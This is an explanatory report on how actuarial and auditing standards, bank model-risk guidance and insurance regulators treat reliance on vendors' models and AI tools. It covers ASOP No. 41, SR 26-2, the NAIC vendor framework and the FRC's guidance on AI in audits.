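An actuary could describe the extent of their reliance by writing, "I relied on a vendor's model for mortality rates and checked them for reasonableness." A board member who reads this learns that part of the estimate came from someone else's model, but not whether to add 2% or 50% to the $16 million.

To decide how much to rely on an estimate, a reader needs to know how wrong the assumption could be and how much an error would change the result. If the actuary reports that a rate from 7 to 12 per 1,000 is plausible for the heart patients, the board can see that claims could range from $14 million to $24 million, and can set aside more money or buy reinsurance. But an actuary who can't judge the rate can't honestly supply that range, so the board gets the least help with the assumption it has most reason to doubt. The actuary can only say what each extra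 death would cost.

ASOP No. 41 sets a demanding general test for actuarial reports. The actuary should describe the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another actuary qualified in the same practice area to judge whether the work is reasonable. Most board members are not actuaries, so they would usually need to hire a second actuary to make that judgment. The description would help that actuary much less if the rate came from a model that no actuary can examine.

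Some of the people who bear the risk may never see the disclosure. People other than the intended users may read an actuary's document, so the actuary should take reasonable steps to present it clearly and fairly, but has no obligation to communicate with those other people. If an insurer runs short of money, its policyholders could suffer from an assumption that the actuary disclaimed in a report to the board.

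### Why an audit report doesn't mention the expert

Under ISA 620, an auditor who gives an unmodified (clean) opinion does not mention the work of their own expert unless law or regulation requires it. An auditor who modifies the opinion may mention the expert if this helps readers understand the modification. In either case, an auditor who mentions the expert must state that doing so does not reduce their own responsibility for the opinion.

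A silent report leaves the signer responsible for everything in both professions. An actuary can change that by speaking up, and an auditor can't.

An earlier US auditing standard on specialists explained the concern behind the audit rule. Readers might think that a reference to a specialist qualifies the auditor's opinion or divides responsibility for it, or that the audit was more thorough than one whose report mentions no specialist. Suppose two insurers have equally sound accounts, but only one audit report mentions that an outside actuary checked the reserves. One investor may find that report more reassuring and another may suspect the auditor of preparing an excuse, although neither has learned anything about the reserves.

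The auditor also has more control than the actuary. Auditors choose their own experts, agree the scope of the work with them and can ask for more work. An actuary may have no say over an assumption the client chose, and it would be harsh to hold the actuary responsible for a figure they openly disputed.

Under the PCAOB's AS 1206, a US auditing standard, the lead auditor of a group of companies can divide responsibility with another accounting firm that audited a subsidiary. The lead auditor's report must state this and show how large a part of the group the subsidiary is, so readers can see how much of the accounts the lead auditor is not responsible for. But the other firm signs its own report and has its own duties under auditing standards, whereas an AI vendor normally gives the insurer a licence agreement, which may well limit the vendor's liability.

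The actuarial and auditing approaches differ most when nobody can judge an important figure. An actuary can disclose the problem and still issue the report, but an auditor has a scope limitation and cannot give a clean opinion by attaching a disclaimer to the figure.

### Does disclosure move the risk onto the reader?

Disclosure lets readers act. A board that learns its actuary disagrees with the mortality rate its managers chose can overrule them, commission a second opinion or hold more money. If actuaries had to take responsibility for every assumption in their reports, many would refuse to work with assumptions they disliked, and the client might find someone less scrupulous or do the calculation without an actuary. Actuaries who don't disclose that they relied on a vendor's work must answer for it, which discourages them from passing it off as their own judgement.

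But a disclaimer can move the risk to someone who is worse at judging it. The actuary may not understand the vendor's model, but they know how to compare predicted deaths with actual ones, and a typical board member doesn't. If the actuary disclaims the rate, the board becomes the last check on it, usually with less access to the vendor as well.

The rule may also give an actuary a reason not to investigate. Suppose the actuary suspects that the rate is too low and that a week's work would confirm it. If they do the work, they must report a significant conflict, which will annoy the managers who chose the model. But if the assignment is too narrow to include that work, they can report that they were unable to judge the rate. The actuary disclaims responsibility either way, but the second report is cheaper and less embarrassing for the client. The duty to validate a model's output limits this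 temptation, though it exempts work that isn't practical, and what counts as practical is open to some argument.

Auditors can't disclaim an expert's conclusion, so they have a stronger incentive to check it. The drawback is that investors don't find out how much a clean opinion depended on the expert. If the expert used an opaque model to test an insurer's reserves, for example, the audit report would normally not mention it.

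Auditors and actuaries can tell readers that they relied on someone else's work and still take responsibility for the result. When ISA 620 permits an auditor to mention an expert, the auditor must do both. The actuary in the first draft disclosure above also did both, by describing the vendor's model and then taking responsibility for the rate. This seems the best approach whenever the signer has enough evidence to judge the figure. A disclaimer is easier to defend when the signer has tried and failed to get that evidence and explains the possible consequences.

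### The revision of ASOP No. 41

The Actuarial Standards Board has been revising ASOP No. 41, *Actuarial Communications*, since at least June 2022, when it released a first draft. The second draft, released in October 2024, expanded the guidance on relying on others. It kept the assumption that the signer is responsible unless the report discloses otherwise. It also explicitly exempts confidential information, which the 2010 version does not.

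Under the second draft, an actuary who disclaims an assumption would disclose how far they had reviewed it, as well as what it was, who set it and why. They would then make one of four statements:

- they reviewed the assumption and found it reasonable and consistent with the assignment
- it does not significantly conflict with what they would consider reasonable
- it does significantly conflict, with an explanation of how it conflicts and why the report still uses it
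- they were unable to judge it, with an explanation of why

An actuary who reports a conflict or an inability to judge would also have to address whether the intended users can rely on the results. This would improve the weaker disclosures in the mortality example. The actuary who preferred 10 deaths per 1,000 would have to explain how the managers' rate conflicts with that view, so the board would learn that the estimate is probably too low. The actuary who couldn't judge the rate for heart patients would have to explain what this means for anyone using the $16 million estimate. Some actuaries might still respond with a stock sentence urging caution.

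The change to the wording on inability could matter for AI. The 2010 version allows only two reasons for being unable to judge an assumption: doing so would take substantial work beyond the assignment, or the actuary is not qualified. A qualified actuary with plenty of time might still be unable to judge an AI model's prediction because no relevant evidence exists. The second draft would let the actuary give that reason.

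The draft would also let actuaries disclaim assumptions they had found reasonable. This could give readers more information, but it might encourage actuaries to disclaim figures they are able to judge.

According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the board received 28 comment letters on the second draft and expanded the discussion of disclosures again in the third. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision (Third exposure draft)* (2026) lists 21 letters on the third draft, including letters from the insurer Allstate and from Verisk Analytics, which sells data and models to insurers.

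The third draft keeps separate statements for an assumption that the actuary found reasonable and one that doesn't conflict significantly with what the actuary considers reasonable. The life insurance council of the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) wanted the board to combine them, or at least to have the actuary confirm in both that they reviewed the assumption. It also objected that actuaries need not say when an assumption prescribed by law is unreasonable. Its example was the legally prescribed tables for waiver of premium, a benefit that excuses disabled policyholders from paying, which nobody has revised for a long time. The council also asked whether the standard applies when an actuary reports on work that a non-actuary performed, which could matter when data scientists build the model.

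Other commentators focused on how responsibility for a report is divided. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026), three pension committees gave the example of a valuation of retirees' medical benefits, where a health actuary may take responsibility for the medical cost assumptions and a pension actuary for everything else. The committees wanted the standard to clearly allow such divisions. Unlike a disclaimer that points to a vendor, this arrangement leaves a qualified actuary responsible for each part.

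The draft defines an intended user as someone "able to rely on" a communication but doesn't define "rely". The health council of the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) worried that this could create undue expectations of the actuary. The Academy proposed defining intended users as the primary audience instead, while keeping regulators as intended users of documents that support regulatory filings.

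The third draft would also let actuaries omit some disclosures if they judge that the intended users will be adequately informed. Kent (2026), writing for the Academy's casualty council, called this "a slippery slope", because regulators, auditors and examiners may need the information even when they are not intended users. She accepted that an actuary might skip disclosures in a meeting with well-informed executives if a full report follows, but wanted no omissions from the report itself. Her proposal would be especially helpful for vendors' models, because an auditor who reads the report a year later may not know that the actuary relied on one, even though the executives who chose it do.

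The 2010 version of the standard still governs. Comments on the third draft of the revision closed on 1 June 2026, and later that month the Actuarial Standards Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* listed that draft as not yet adopted. The board scheduled further meetings for 21–23 September and 2–4 December (Actuarial Standards Board, 2026). Even if it adopts the revision in September, the usual four-month wait would delay the new rules until late January 2027. Kent asked for a longer wait because insurers' actuaries often start preparing their documents more than four months ahead.

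## What must banks and insurers do before using a vendor's model?

An actuary or auditor with questions about a vendor's model usually has to ask the bank or insurer that bought it. If the buyer never obtained the vendor's test results, or promised to keep them secret, the actuary or auditor may not see them. So the rules on what banks and insurers should collect from vendors affect how much evidence these professionals have.

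US regulators have set most of these rules through guidance rather than binding law. In 2026 the banking agencies loosened their guidance, and insurance regulators softened a plan to make vendors register.

### How a bank validates a model

From 2011 the main US guidance for banks was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

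Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets licenses a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan within a year. The vendor keeps the formula secret. The bank uses the estimates to approve loans and calculate the expected losses in its accounts, so its auditor also needs evidence about the model. Under SR 26-2, validation has three parts and generally takes place before the bank first uses the model.

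**Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory isn't always practical. For some models, a bank may do better to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the output, or to compare the model with others.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's predictions with what happened. The bank might find this after a year (the figures are invented):

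| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 4,000 | 100 | 220 |
| All other businesses | 16,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | 520 |

Banks often correct a model with an overlay, an adjustment to its output. Here the bank could raise every estimate by 30%, which would make the total right. But it would then predict 130 defaults among restaurants, 90 too few, and 390 among other businesses, 90 too many. The loss estimate in the accounts might look fine while the bank went on charging restaurants too little interest and turning away sound customers.

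**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. For example, a bank might investigate the model whenever defaults in any industry exceed predictions by 15%, or when the bank starts lending to farms.

The vendor may have developed the model from loans that included hardly any restaurants. A bank could have anticipated the problem by asking about the development data before signing the contract. If it relied on outcomes alone, it might have learned of the problem only after a year of losses, unless it had enough old loans to test the model on first. So information from the vendor is valuable even when a buyer can test the output.

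The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. With a vendor's model, these experts may correctly identify a flaw but be unable to get it fixed, because the vendor has many other customers to consider. They therefore need the authority to limit the bank's use of the model, adjust its output, or end its use.

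### When the vendor withholds the details

SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or method it would have if it had built the model itself, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice is for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and to keep checking whether the model is accurate and fit for its purpose. If the vendor customises the model for the bank, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the changes. An outside party can validate the model.

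A vendor may withhold details that a bank should understand, but a summary of them is sometimes enough. To anticipate the problem with restaurants, for example, the bank needed to know which industries and years the vendor's data covered, but did not need to see the individual loans.

The agencies expected more of vendors in 2011. RiskSpan, a consulting firm, quotes the agencies' instruction that banks "require the vendor to provide developmental evidence" about a product's components, design and intended use. As late as October 2025, the FDIC's *Model Risk Management*, a module for bank examiners, suggested that a bank's standards for choosing vendor models might call for this evidence and for test results showing that the model works.

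| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the design | The bank should require it from the vendor | The bank should develop an understanding of the design |
| The vendor's test results | The vendor should provide them | No specific request, though the bank should understand the model's performance |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Loss of the vendor's product | The bank should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

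The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for validating vendors' models as "streamlined". The new text is less demanding than SR 11-7, although even SR 11-7 did not require banks to see the code. Under SR 11-7, banks with limited access could rely more on testing how a model responded to different inputs and on comparing it with other models.

The change may matter most in negotiations. A bank could once tell a reluctant vendor that regulators expected banks to require certain documents. The bank can still ask for those documents, but the vendor can now reply that regulators no longer specify them.

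UK regulators expect more of banks under SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority put into effect in May 2024. Banks should satisfy themselves that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as their own, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to them, and monitor the model against their own outcomes. But SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements.

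### The limits of SR 26-2

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually complex or widely used. Most US banks are far below the threshold, and many of them buy models because they can't afford to build their own.

SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalised a rule that made the standard for finding such a practice stricter, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026).

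Without enforcement, a bank may have less on file about its model, but its auditor still needs the same evidence. If the $60 billion bank decides not to validate its default model, its regulators may not object. The auditor must still obtain sufficient appropriate evidence for the loan losses, and may have to do tests that the bank skipped.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks such as making payments. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so it would apply to the default model even if that model were a neural network.

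A bank could use both kinds together. For example, a language model might read each borrower's accounts and extract the profit figure, which the bank then enters into the default model. SR 26-2 covers the default model but not the language model. If the language model often misreads losses as profits, the bank might still catch the errors when it checks the default model's inputs. But if the language model itself recommends whether to approve the loan, the guidance may not cover any model in the process. The agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope.

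### Have the agencies consulted on AI?

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said they would ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. According to the consulting firm CRA (2026), the request was still only planned on 9 July. It does not seem to have appeared since.

Tolomia (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks were doing, and had not required any specific practices. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

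On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. It focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems. Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure more than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

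The OCC's framework covers vendors, testing and documentation, but it doesn't fill the gap that SR 26-2 left, because it sets no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The OCC does recognise that validation may have to change for systems that can give different answers to the same question, or that a vendor updates continuously.

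### What insurers should put in their contracts

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can issue to its own insurers. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it by early 2026. The bulletin sets out what regulators expect in an insurer's written AI programme. It creates no new law, but states that existing laws, such as those against unfair discrimination, apply to decisions insurers make with AI.

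The programme should cover how the insurer investigates vendors and their AI systems. Where appropriate and available, the insurer's contracts should give it the right to audit the vendor or receive reports from qualified auditors, and should require the vendor to cooperate when regulators investigate the insurer's use of the product. A vendor can make these terms unavailable by refusing them, so the word "available" weakens the standard considerably.

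An audit right can also be of limited use, because a report on a vendor's controls is weak evidence that its model is accurate. An insurer using a driver score might learn more under a contract that lets it obtain scores for invented drivers and past customers and requires the vendor to notify it of changes.

The contract should also let the insurer show its actuary and auditor what it learns. Otherwise the insurer could hold evidence its auditor needs and be unable to share it.

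Regulators in twelve states piloted an NAIC tool for examining insurers' AI systems, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot. An examiner's questions may prompt an insurer to collect documents that its actuary has long requested.

### From compulsory to voluntary registration

The NAIC has also been working on a way to oversee vendors directly. A December 2025 draft would have required vendors to register with state regulators before insurers could use their data or models. NAIC (2025) offered extra time for the process. ACLI, the trade association for US life insurers, asked for a voluntary scheme that covered only certain AI models and excluded data vendors. In March 2026 the working group was considering narrower requirements, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

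In the draft of 8 July 2026, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), registration had become voluntary. This first phase covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, and it still includes data vendors. A vendor that registers would:

- describe its governance and the purpose, inputs, limitations and validation of its models
- answer regulators' requests for information within set times
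- report material changes to its data and models
- have a senior leader attest every year that its governance works and that its products comply with insurance law in each state where insurers use them

The attestation is weaker than one from an independent practitioner, because an executive of the vendor would be vouching for its product. The executive may also be unable to know whether the product complies, because compliance can depend on how an insurer uses it. For example, a driver score might be lawful in one insurer's pricing but discriminate unfairly when another insurer combines it with other factors.

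If an insurer uses a model from a vendor that hasn't registered, a regulator could still require the insurer to include the model in its filing, or require the vendor to provide it directly. If the vendor refused to provide information, the regulator could prohibit insurers in the state from using the model for pricing or underwriting.

Under the proposed framework, the insurer would remain fully responsible for complying with the law. It would have to validate the model on its own business and make sure its contracts give it and its regulators the information they need. Some states may need to change their laws to keep vendors' information confidential.

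### Can a small buyer get answers from a large vendor?

A bank with $800 million in assets has little leverage over a large vendor. If the bank left, the vendor would lose a tiny part of its revenue, but the bank might have to replace software that runs most of its business. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that the OCC, in informal discussions with community banks, found restrictive contracts, limited access to the banks' own data, and nondisclosure agreements that made it hard to see what vendors were doing. If rules required such a bank to obtain more information from its vendor, it might be unable to comply.

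The banking agencies have responded partly by proposing to expect less. Their 2023 guidance on vendors and other third parties listed matters to consider when negotiating a contract, including a right to audit. The replacement they proposed in September 2026 omits such lists. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could decide that other factors make up for information a financial technology company cannot share. The bank would remain liable for what the vendor does on its behalf. The agencies extended the comment period in November, according to Newsroom America.

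This is fairer to small banks, but it gives their auditors no more evidence. The proposal would also let banks work together or use reviews by consultants, auditors and standard-setting organisations, which is more promising. Suppose a thorough review of the default model costs $200,000. Few small banks would pay that, but 400 of them could split it for $500 each, and a vendor would find it harder to refuse 400 customers than one.

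Pooling can also help small banks distinguish a model's errors from chance. A bank with 500 business loans and a predicted default rate of 2% would expect 10 defaults. If defaults are roughly independent, chance typically moves that number by about 3, so 13 defaults would be weak evidence that the model's prediction is too low. If forty such banks averaged 13 defaults each, they would have 520 in total against a predicted 400, a gap that chance would almost never explain. The evidence would be weaker in a recession, because many businesses would fail for the same reason.

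A shared review still can't show that a model suits each bank. A model that works well across the forty banks could fail at one that lends mostly to restaurants. And if the reviewers miss a flaw, every bank that relied on them will have the same problem at once.

What the reviewers examine also matters. The FDIC wants an independent body to help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines on third-party risk, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Such a certificate could save banks a lot of paperwork but, like a report on controls, it would not show that the vendor's models are accurate. The Florida Commission's reviews of hurricane models are more useful for judging accuracy because its specialists examine the models themselves.

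Regulators have more power than any group of buyers, because they can keep a product out of a market. The threat of a ban is most credible against a vendor that insurers can easily replace. If half the insurers in a state use the same score, banning it would force them all to revise their prices, so the regulator might well hesitate.

What a vendor tells a regulator may not reach the professional who signs. Under the NAIC's July draft, the registry would be open to regulators and much of its content would be confidential. An insurer's actuary might learn that a vendor had registered, but not what the vendor had disclosed about the model's limitations. The actuary would have to get that information through the insurer's contract with the vendor, or test the model without it.

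## What do professional bodies say about using AI tools?

Auditors and actuaries also use AI in their own work. An auditor might have a language model summarise contracts, and an actuary might have one write code. If the tool makes a mistake, the error enters the professional's own evidence, not just the client's figures. Professional bodies have mostly responded with guidance on how existing rules apply, and the most detailed guidance for auditors comes from the UK's FRC.

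### Documentation and explainability

The FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance adds no requirements, so the FRC still assesses audit firms only against existing standards. Much of the guidance concerns a hypothetical firm that audits a listed retailer and builds a tool to find fraudulent journals, the entries in a company's accounting records.

The AI tool in the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) looks for journal entries that are unusual compared with the rest. Older software selects entries by fixed rules, such as the time of day they were posted. The audit firm uses both methods because transactions that a company regularly posts to the wrong account won't look unusual.

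If the firm uses a neural network, it adds interpretability measures to estimate which features of a journal contributed most to the network flagging it. The FRC accepts these explanations even though they describe how inputs affect outputs rather than what happens inside the network.

The auditors soon need such an explanation. The tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors check the values and find them correct, which suggests that the other journals with the same description may be the odd ones. They investigate those and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. If the tool had only listed suspicious entries, the auditors could easily have cleared them and stopped.

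The FRC therefore expects the level of explanation to depend on how auditors use a tool. Suppose an auditor asks a language model about a company's industry and checks every answer against the source it cites. The FRC thinks the firm may need to document less about this tool, because the auditor is relying on the sources.

Firms can keep most of their documentation centrally, including their reasons for believing a tool works. The file for each audit should usually record the tool's version, why the auditors thought it was appropriate, how they made sure the input data were complete and accurate, and how they used the results. The FRC recognises that a firm may be unable to get some of the information that would be kept centrally if it buys the tool.

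| Subject | Tool the firm built | Tool the firm bought |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The data, choice of model, training and performance criteria | The vendor may not share the full history, but the firm should know which versions the vendor supports and how it updates them |
| Whether it works | The firm's governance and its tests | The firm may rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended |
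| Explainability | How the firm designed the tool to be explainable | The firm judges this from whatever information it can get |

Some vendors update their tools continuously without numbering the versions. In that case the firm should document how it makes sure the tool remains appropriate.

Independent assurance helps only if it covers the tool's performance as well as the vendor's controls.

### The risks of generative and agentic AI

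In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it called the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses, including translating documents, matching records to the items an auditor is testing, and automating some audit procedures.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

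**Deficient output** means the tool produces something wrong or incomplete. A language model can invent information, leave out something important, distort a document's meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. The auditor can also cause the problem, for example by giving the tool last year's memo when the company has changed since.

Agentic systems can add to these errors. One model may plan the work and give instructions to other parts of the system. As it condenses the auditor's original request to save space, the goal it works toward can drift from what the auditor asked for. A small early error can also grow as later steps build on it.

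**Misuse of output** can happen even when the output is correct. Suppose a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of each entire contract may not look for other obligations, such as a promise to clean up a site.

**Non-compliant methodology** means that the firm's own instructions allow an approach that doesn't meet auditing standards. The tool may work and the auditors may use it as instructed, but the firm has overestimated what the results prove. For example, an AI tool might review every sale a company made but provide less evidence about each one than an auditor would get by checking the invoice and delivery record. The FRC thinks it may not be possible to compare these two kinds of evidence numerically.

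### How firms can reduce the risks

The FRC describes four kinds of measures that reduce the risk of deficient output: system design, certification (the firm's process for deciding whether a tool works well enough for a particular use), staff training and governance, and human review. A firm can do less of one of these if it does more of another. For instance, if auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, so human review may need to be more thorough.

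An audit firm usually can't examine the data behind a language model, because the vendor may not share it. The firm may also be unable to evaluate the model's internal logic. The FRC says the firm may still be able to use the model, but either problem may mean it should test the model more. The tests may include ordinary cases, unusual ones, and cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Firms may certify the model again if the vendor changes it, if auditors want to use it for something else, or if problems appear.

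The FRC also argues that a firm may reasonably tolerate more errors from an AI tool if using it makes the whole audit less risky. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 sales contracts contain an accounting error. An auditor who tests 50 contracts at random will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Now suppose an AI tool chooses the 50 contracts and has an 80% chance of including each of the bad ones. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in ten million:

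0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

But the misses may not be independent. Perhaps one salesperson wrote all ten contracts and used the same unusual refund clause. A tool that misreads the clause once may misread it every time, and the auditor would then miss all ten contracts. The FRC's argument is sound, but a firm needs to know both how often a tool makes errors and whether those errors tend to occur together.

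### An example: choosing contracts to test

One of the FRC's two illustrative examples is a tool of this kind. It chooses which contracts an auditor will test to check whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly.

The software first divides the contracts into sections and labels them, so that the language model can cite where it found something. The model then extracts terms that may indicate risk. Some are simple, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract. Others require judgement, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods gradually or all at once, and the model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. When its confidence is low, it is supposed to refer the question to the auditor.

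Ordinary software then adds up a risk score for each contract. The auditor tests every contract above a set score and can see which terms contributed to each contract's score.

The FRC doesn't give any scores, so suppose a refund clause is worth 2 points, a contract longer than three years 1 point, and doubt about when the customer takes control 3 points. The auditor tests contracts that score at least 4. A contract with a refund clause and doubt about control scores 5, so the auditor tests it. If the model fails to detect the refund clause, the contract scores 3 and the auditor doesn't test it. With a threshold of 3, the auditor would test this contract despite the error, but would also have to test every long contract with a refund clause.

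Before releasing the tool, the firm has accounting specialists help write the prompts and choose the scores. It tests each prompt separately, then tests the whole tool on contracts from different industries. It includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model flags them as needing help. Auditors must use the firm's prewritten prompts, and their training covers what to do with the contracts the tool selects.

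The firm starts with the assurance it needs about revenue, then considers how much other audit procedures will provide and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. It uses these to estimate how well the tool must identify risky contracts, and sets the threshold to match.

The auditor considers whether the tool's overall results fit what they know about the company, rather than checking its classification of each contract. While testing the selected contracts, they also watch for signs of a wider problem. They then record in the audit file why the tool was appropriate, which contracts it selected, what risks it found in them and what testing the auditor did.

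The auditor will probably notice if the tool selects a harmless contract, because they will test it, but they may never look at a risky contract that the tool wrongly rejects. The firm therefore depends heavily on the tests it runs before releasing the tool. The FRC considers the tool's performance in those tests a good proxy for its performance in real audits, but this holds only if the real contracts resemble the ones in the tests. The tool could fail at a company that sells in an unusual way.

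The FRC's other example is safer in this respect. A language model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The firm considered a more complex tool that might have made reading them unnecessary, but doubted that current models could produce good enough summaries consistently.

### How the largest firms certify their tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated audit tools, including those that use AI. Most firms had well-established processes, but some had less mature processes with no documented policy.

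All six firms tested whether their tools worked as intended, which might involve comparing a tool's output with the expected result or reviewing its code. Only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, while the others said they would put this information in training and guidance. Some older tools had never been through formal certification.

The firms acknowledged that their processes might not cover the additional risks of AI, and they were planning changes. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using AI tools. At the time, the firms used generative AI only for purposes such as chatbots and productivity, not to assess risks or gather audit evidence.

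Firms monitored tools less rigorously than they certified them. They mostly counted how many audit teams used their more popular tools, often to manage software licences. None formally measured whether the tools improved audits.

Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and typically relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice. Two firms asked these people to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. Relying on someone to notice is risky if a vendor can change a language model without telling its customers. Regular checks would help, although three years is a long time for a product that may change several times a year.

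These findings are based on evidence the firms supplied in the second quarter of 2024, and the FRC warned that the firms' processes might have changed since. The FRC planned a further review for 2026, but in September its *Audit Thematic Reviews* still listed the June 2025 report as the latest.

### Who answers for the tool's work?

Using AI doesn't reduce an auditor's responsibility. The FRC states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable". The audit firm is responsible for its system of quality management, and the partner who leads an audit is responsible for its quality.

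The IAASB takes the same approach internationally and treats its existing quality management standards as sufficient. ISQM 1 requires firms to aim to obtain, maintain and use appropriate technology, and ISA 220 makes the lead partner responsible for managing quality on each audit. The board is adding four non-binding guides on AI-enabled audit tools. It has published Guide 1 and expects to publish the others in 2027.

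In the United States, the PCAOB has not written a separate auditing standard for AI. In June 2024 it adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which cover auditors' use of software to analyse electronic data, whether or not the software uses AI. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. PCAOB staff reported in July 2024 that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. The firms told the staff that people who used these tools remained responsible for the results.

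In guidance published in November 2026, the FRC warned that giving a company insights from AI can threaten the auditor's independence, especially if the work behind those insights was not part of the audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The guidance also covers auditors who let a company use a tool to generate its own insights. For example, if the retailer's managers used the auditor's tool to choose which journals to correct, the auditor could be checking decisions that their own tool had influenced.

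### Guidance for actuaries

The FRC also regulates UK actuarial work, and its actuarial guidance is stricter about opaque models than its audit guidance. The FRC suggests that an audit firm that can't evaluate a language model's internal logic may be able to make up for this with more testing. But an actuary who can't understand an AI model, even indirectly, may be unable to comply with TAS 100.

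This difference partly reflects how the professions use models. The audit tool in the FRC's example selects contracts for a person to test, whereas an actuary's model may produce the estimate that the client uses. But auditors may also use AI output directly as evidence, and actuaries may use AI for minor tasks, so a rule based on how the output is used would make more sense than one based on the profession.

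The International Actuarial Association's AI task force has published non-binding papers on governing, testing and documenting AI models. The revised ISAP 1 could eventually have more influence than these papers if national bodies adopt it.

No US actuarial standard is specific to AI, but the Actuarial Standards Board's general standards on models, data and communications still apply. In 2024 the American Academy of Actuaries published a non-binding discussion paper on how the profession's existing code and standards apply to generative AI. An actuary who uses generative AI remains responsible for the work.

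How much these standards require depends on what the actuary asks the AI to do. If a language model writes a program that calculates reserves, the actuary can read the program, run it on last year's claims and compare the results with the existing calculation. The actuary doesn't need to know why the model wrote a particular line.

Now suppose the actuary gives the model 400 claim files and asks it to estimate the final cost of each claim. There is no program to read, and the true costs may not be known for years. The actuary could test the model on older claims that the insurer has already settled, giving it only the information available before settlement. Even then, the model's training data might include news reports of how some of those claims ended.

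### How appraisers approach the same problem

Real estate appraisers in the United States have long used automated valuation models, which estimate a property's value from data on sales and buildings. The Appraisal Standards Board writes the profession's standards, and its existing advice on these models is that an appraiser need not understand the algorithm but should be able to describe the overall process and check that the results reflect the local market.

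In 2026 the board issued draft advice on tools that appraisers can inspect only to a limited extent. Like the FRC's audit guidance, it addresses how a professional can use such a tool as well as whether they can inspect it.

Appraisers can check a model's output more easily than many actuaries can, because houses sell often. If a model values a house at $500,000 and three similar houses nearby have just sold for about $420,000, the appraiser has good reason to doubt the model. Checking is much harder for a remote property with no recent sales nearby, just as it is for an actuary estimating losses from a rare storm.

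### How much evidence is enough?

These bodies are much clearer about who is responsible than about how much evidence that person needs. The FRC sets no pass mark for AI tools and leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement. If two audit firms tested the same contract tool, one might reject it for missing 5% of risky contracts while the other accepted it with a miss rate of 15%, and both could be following the guidance.

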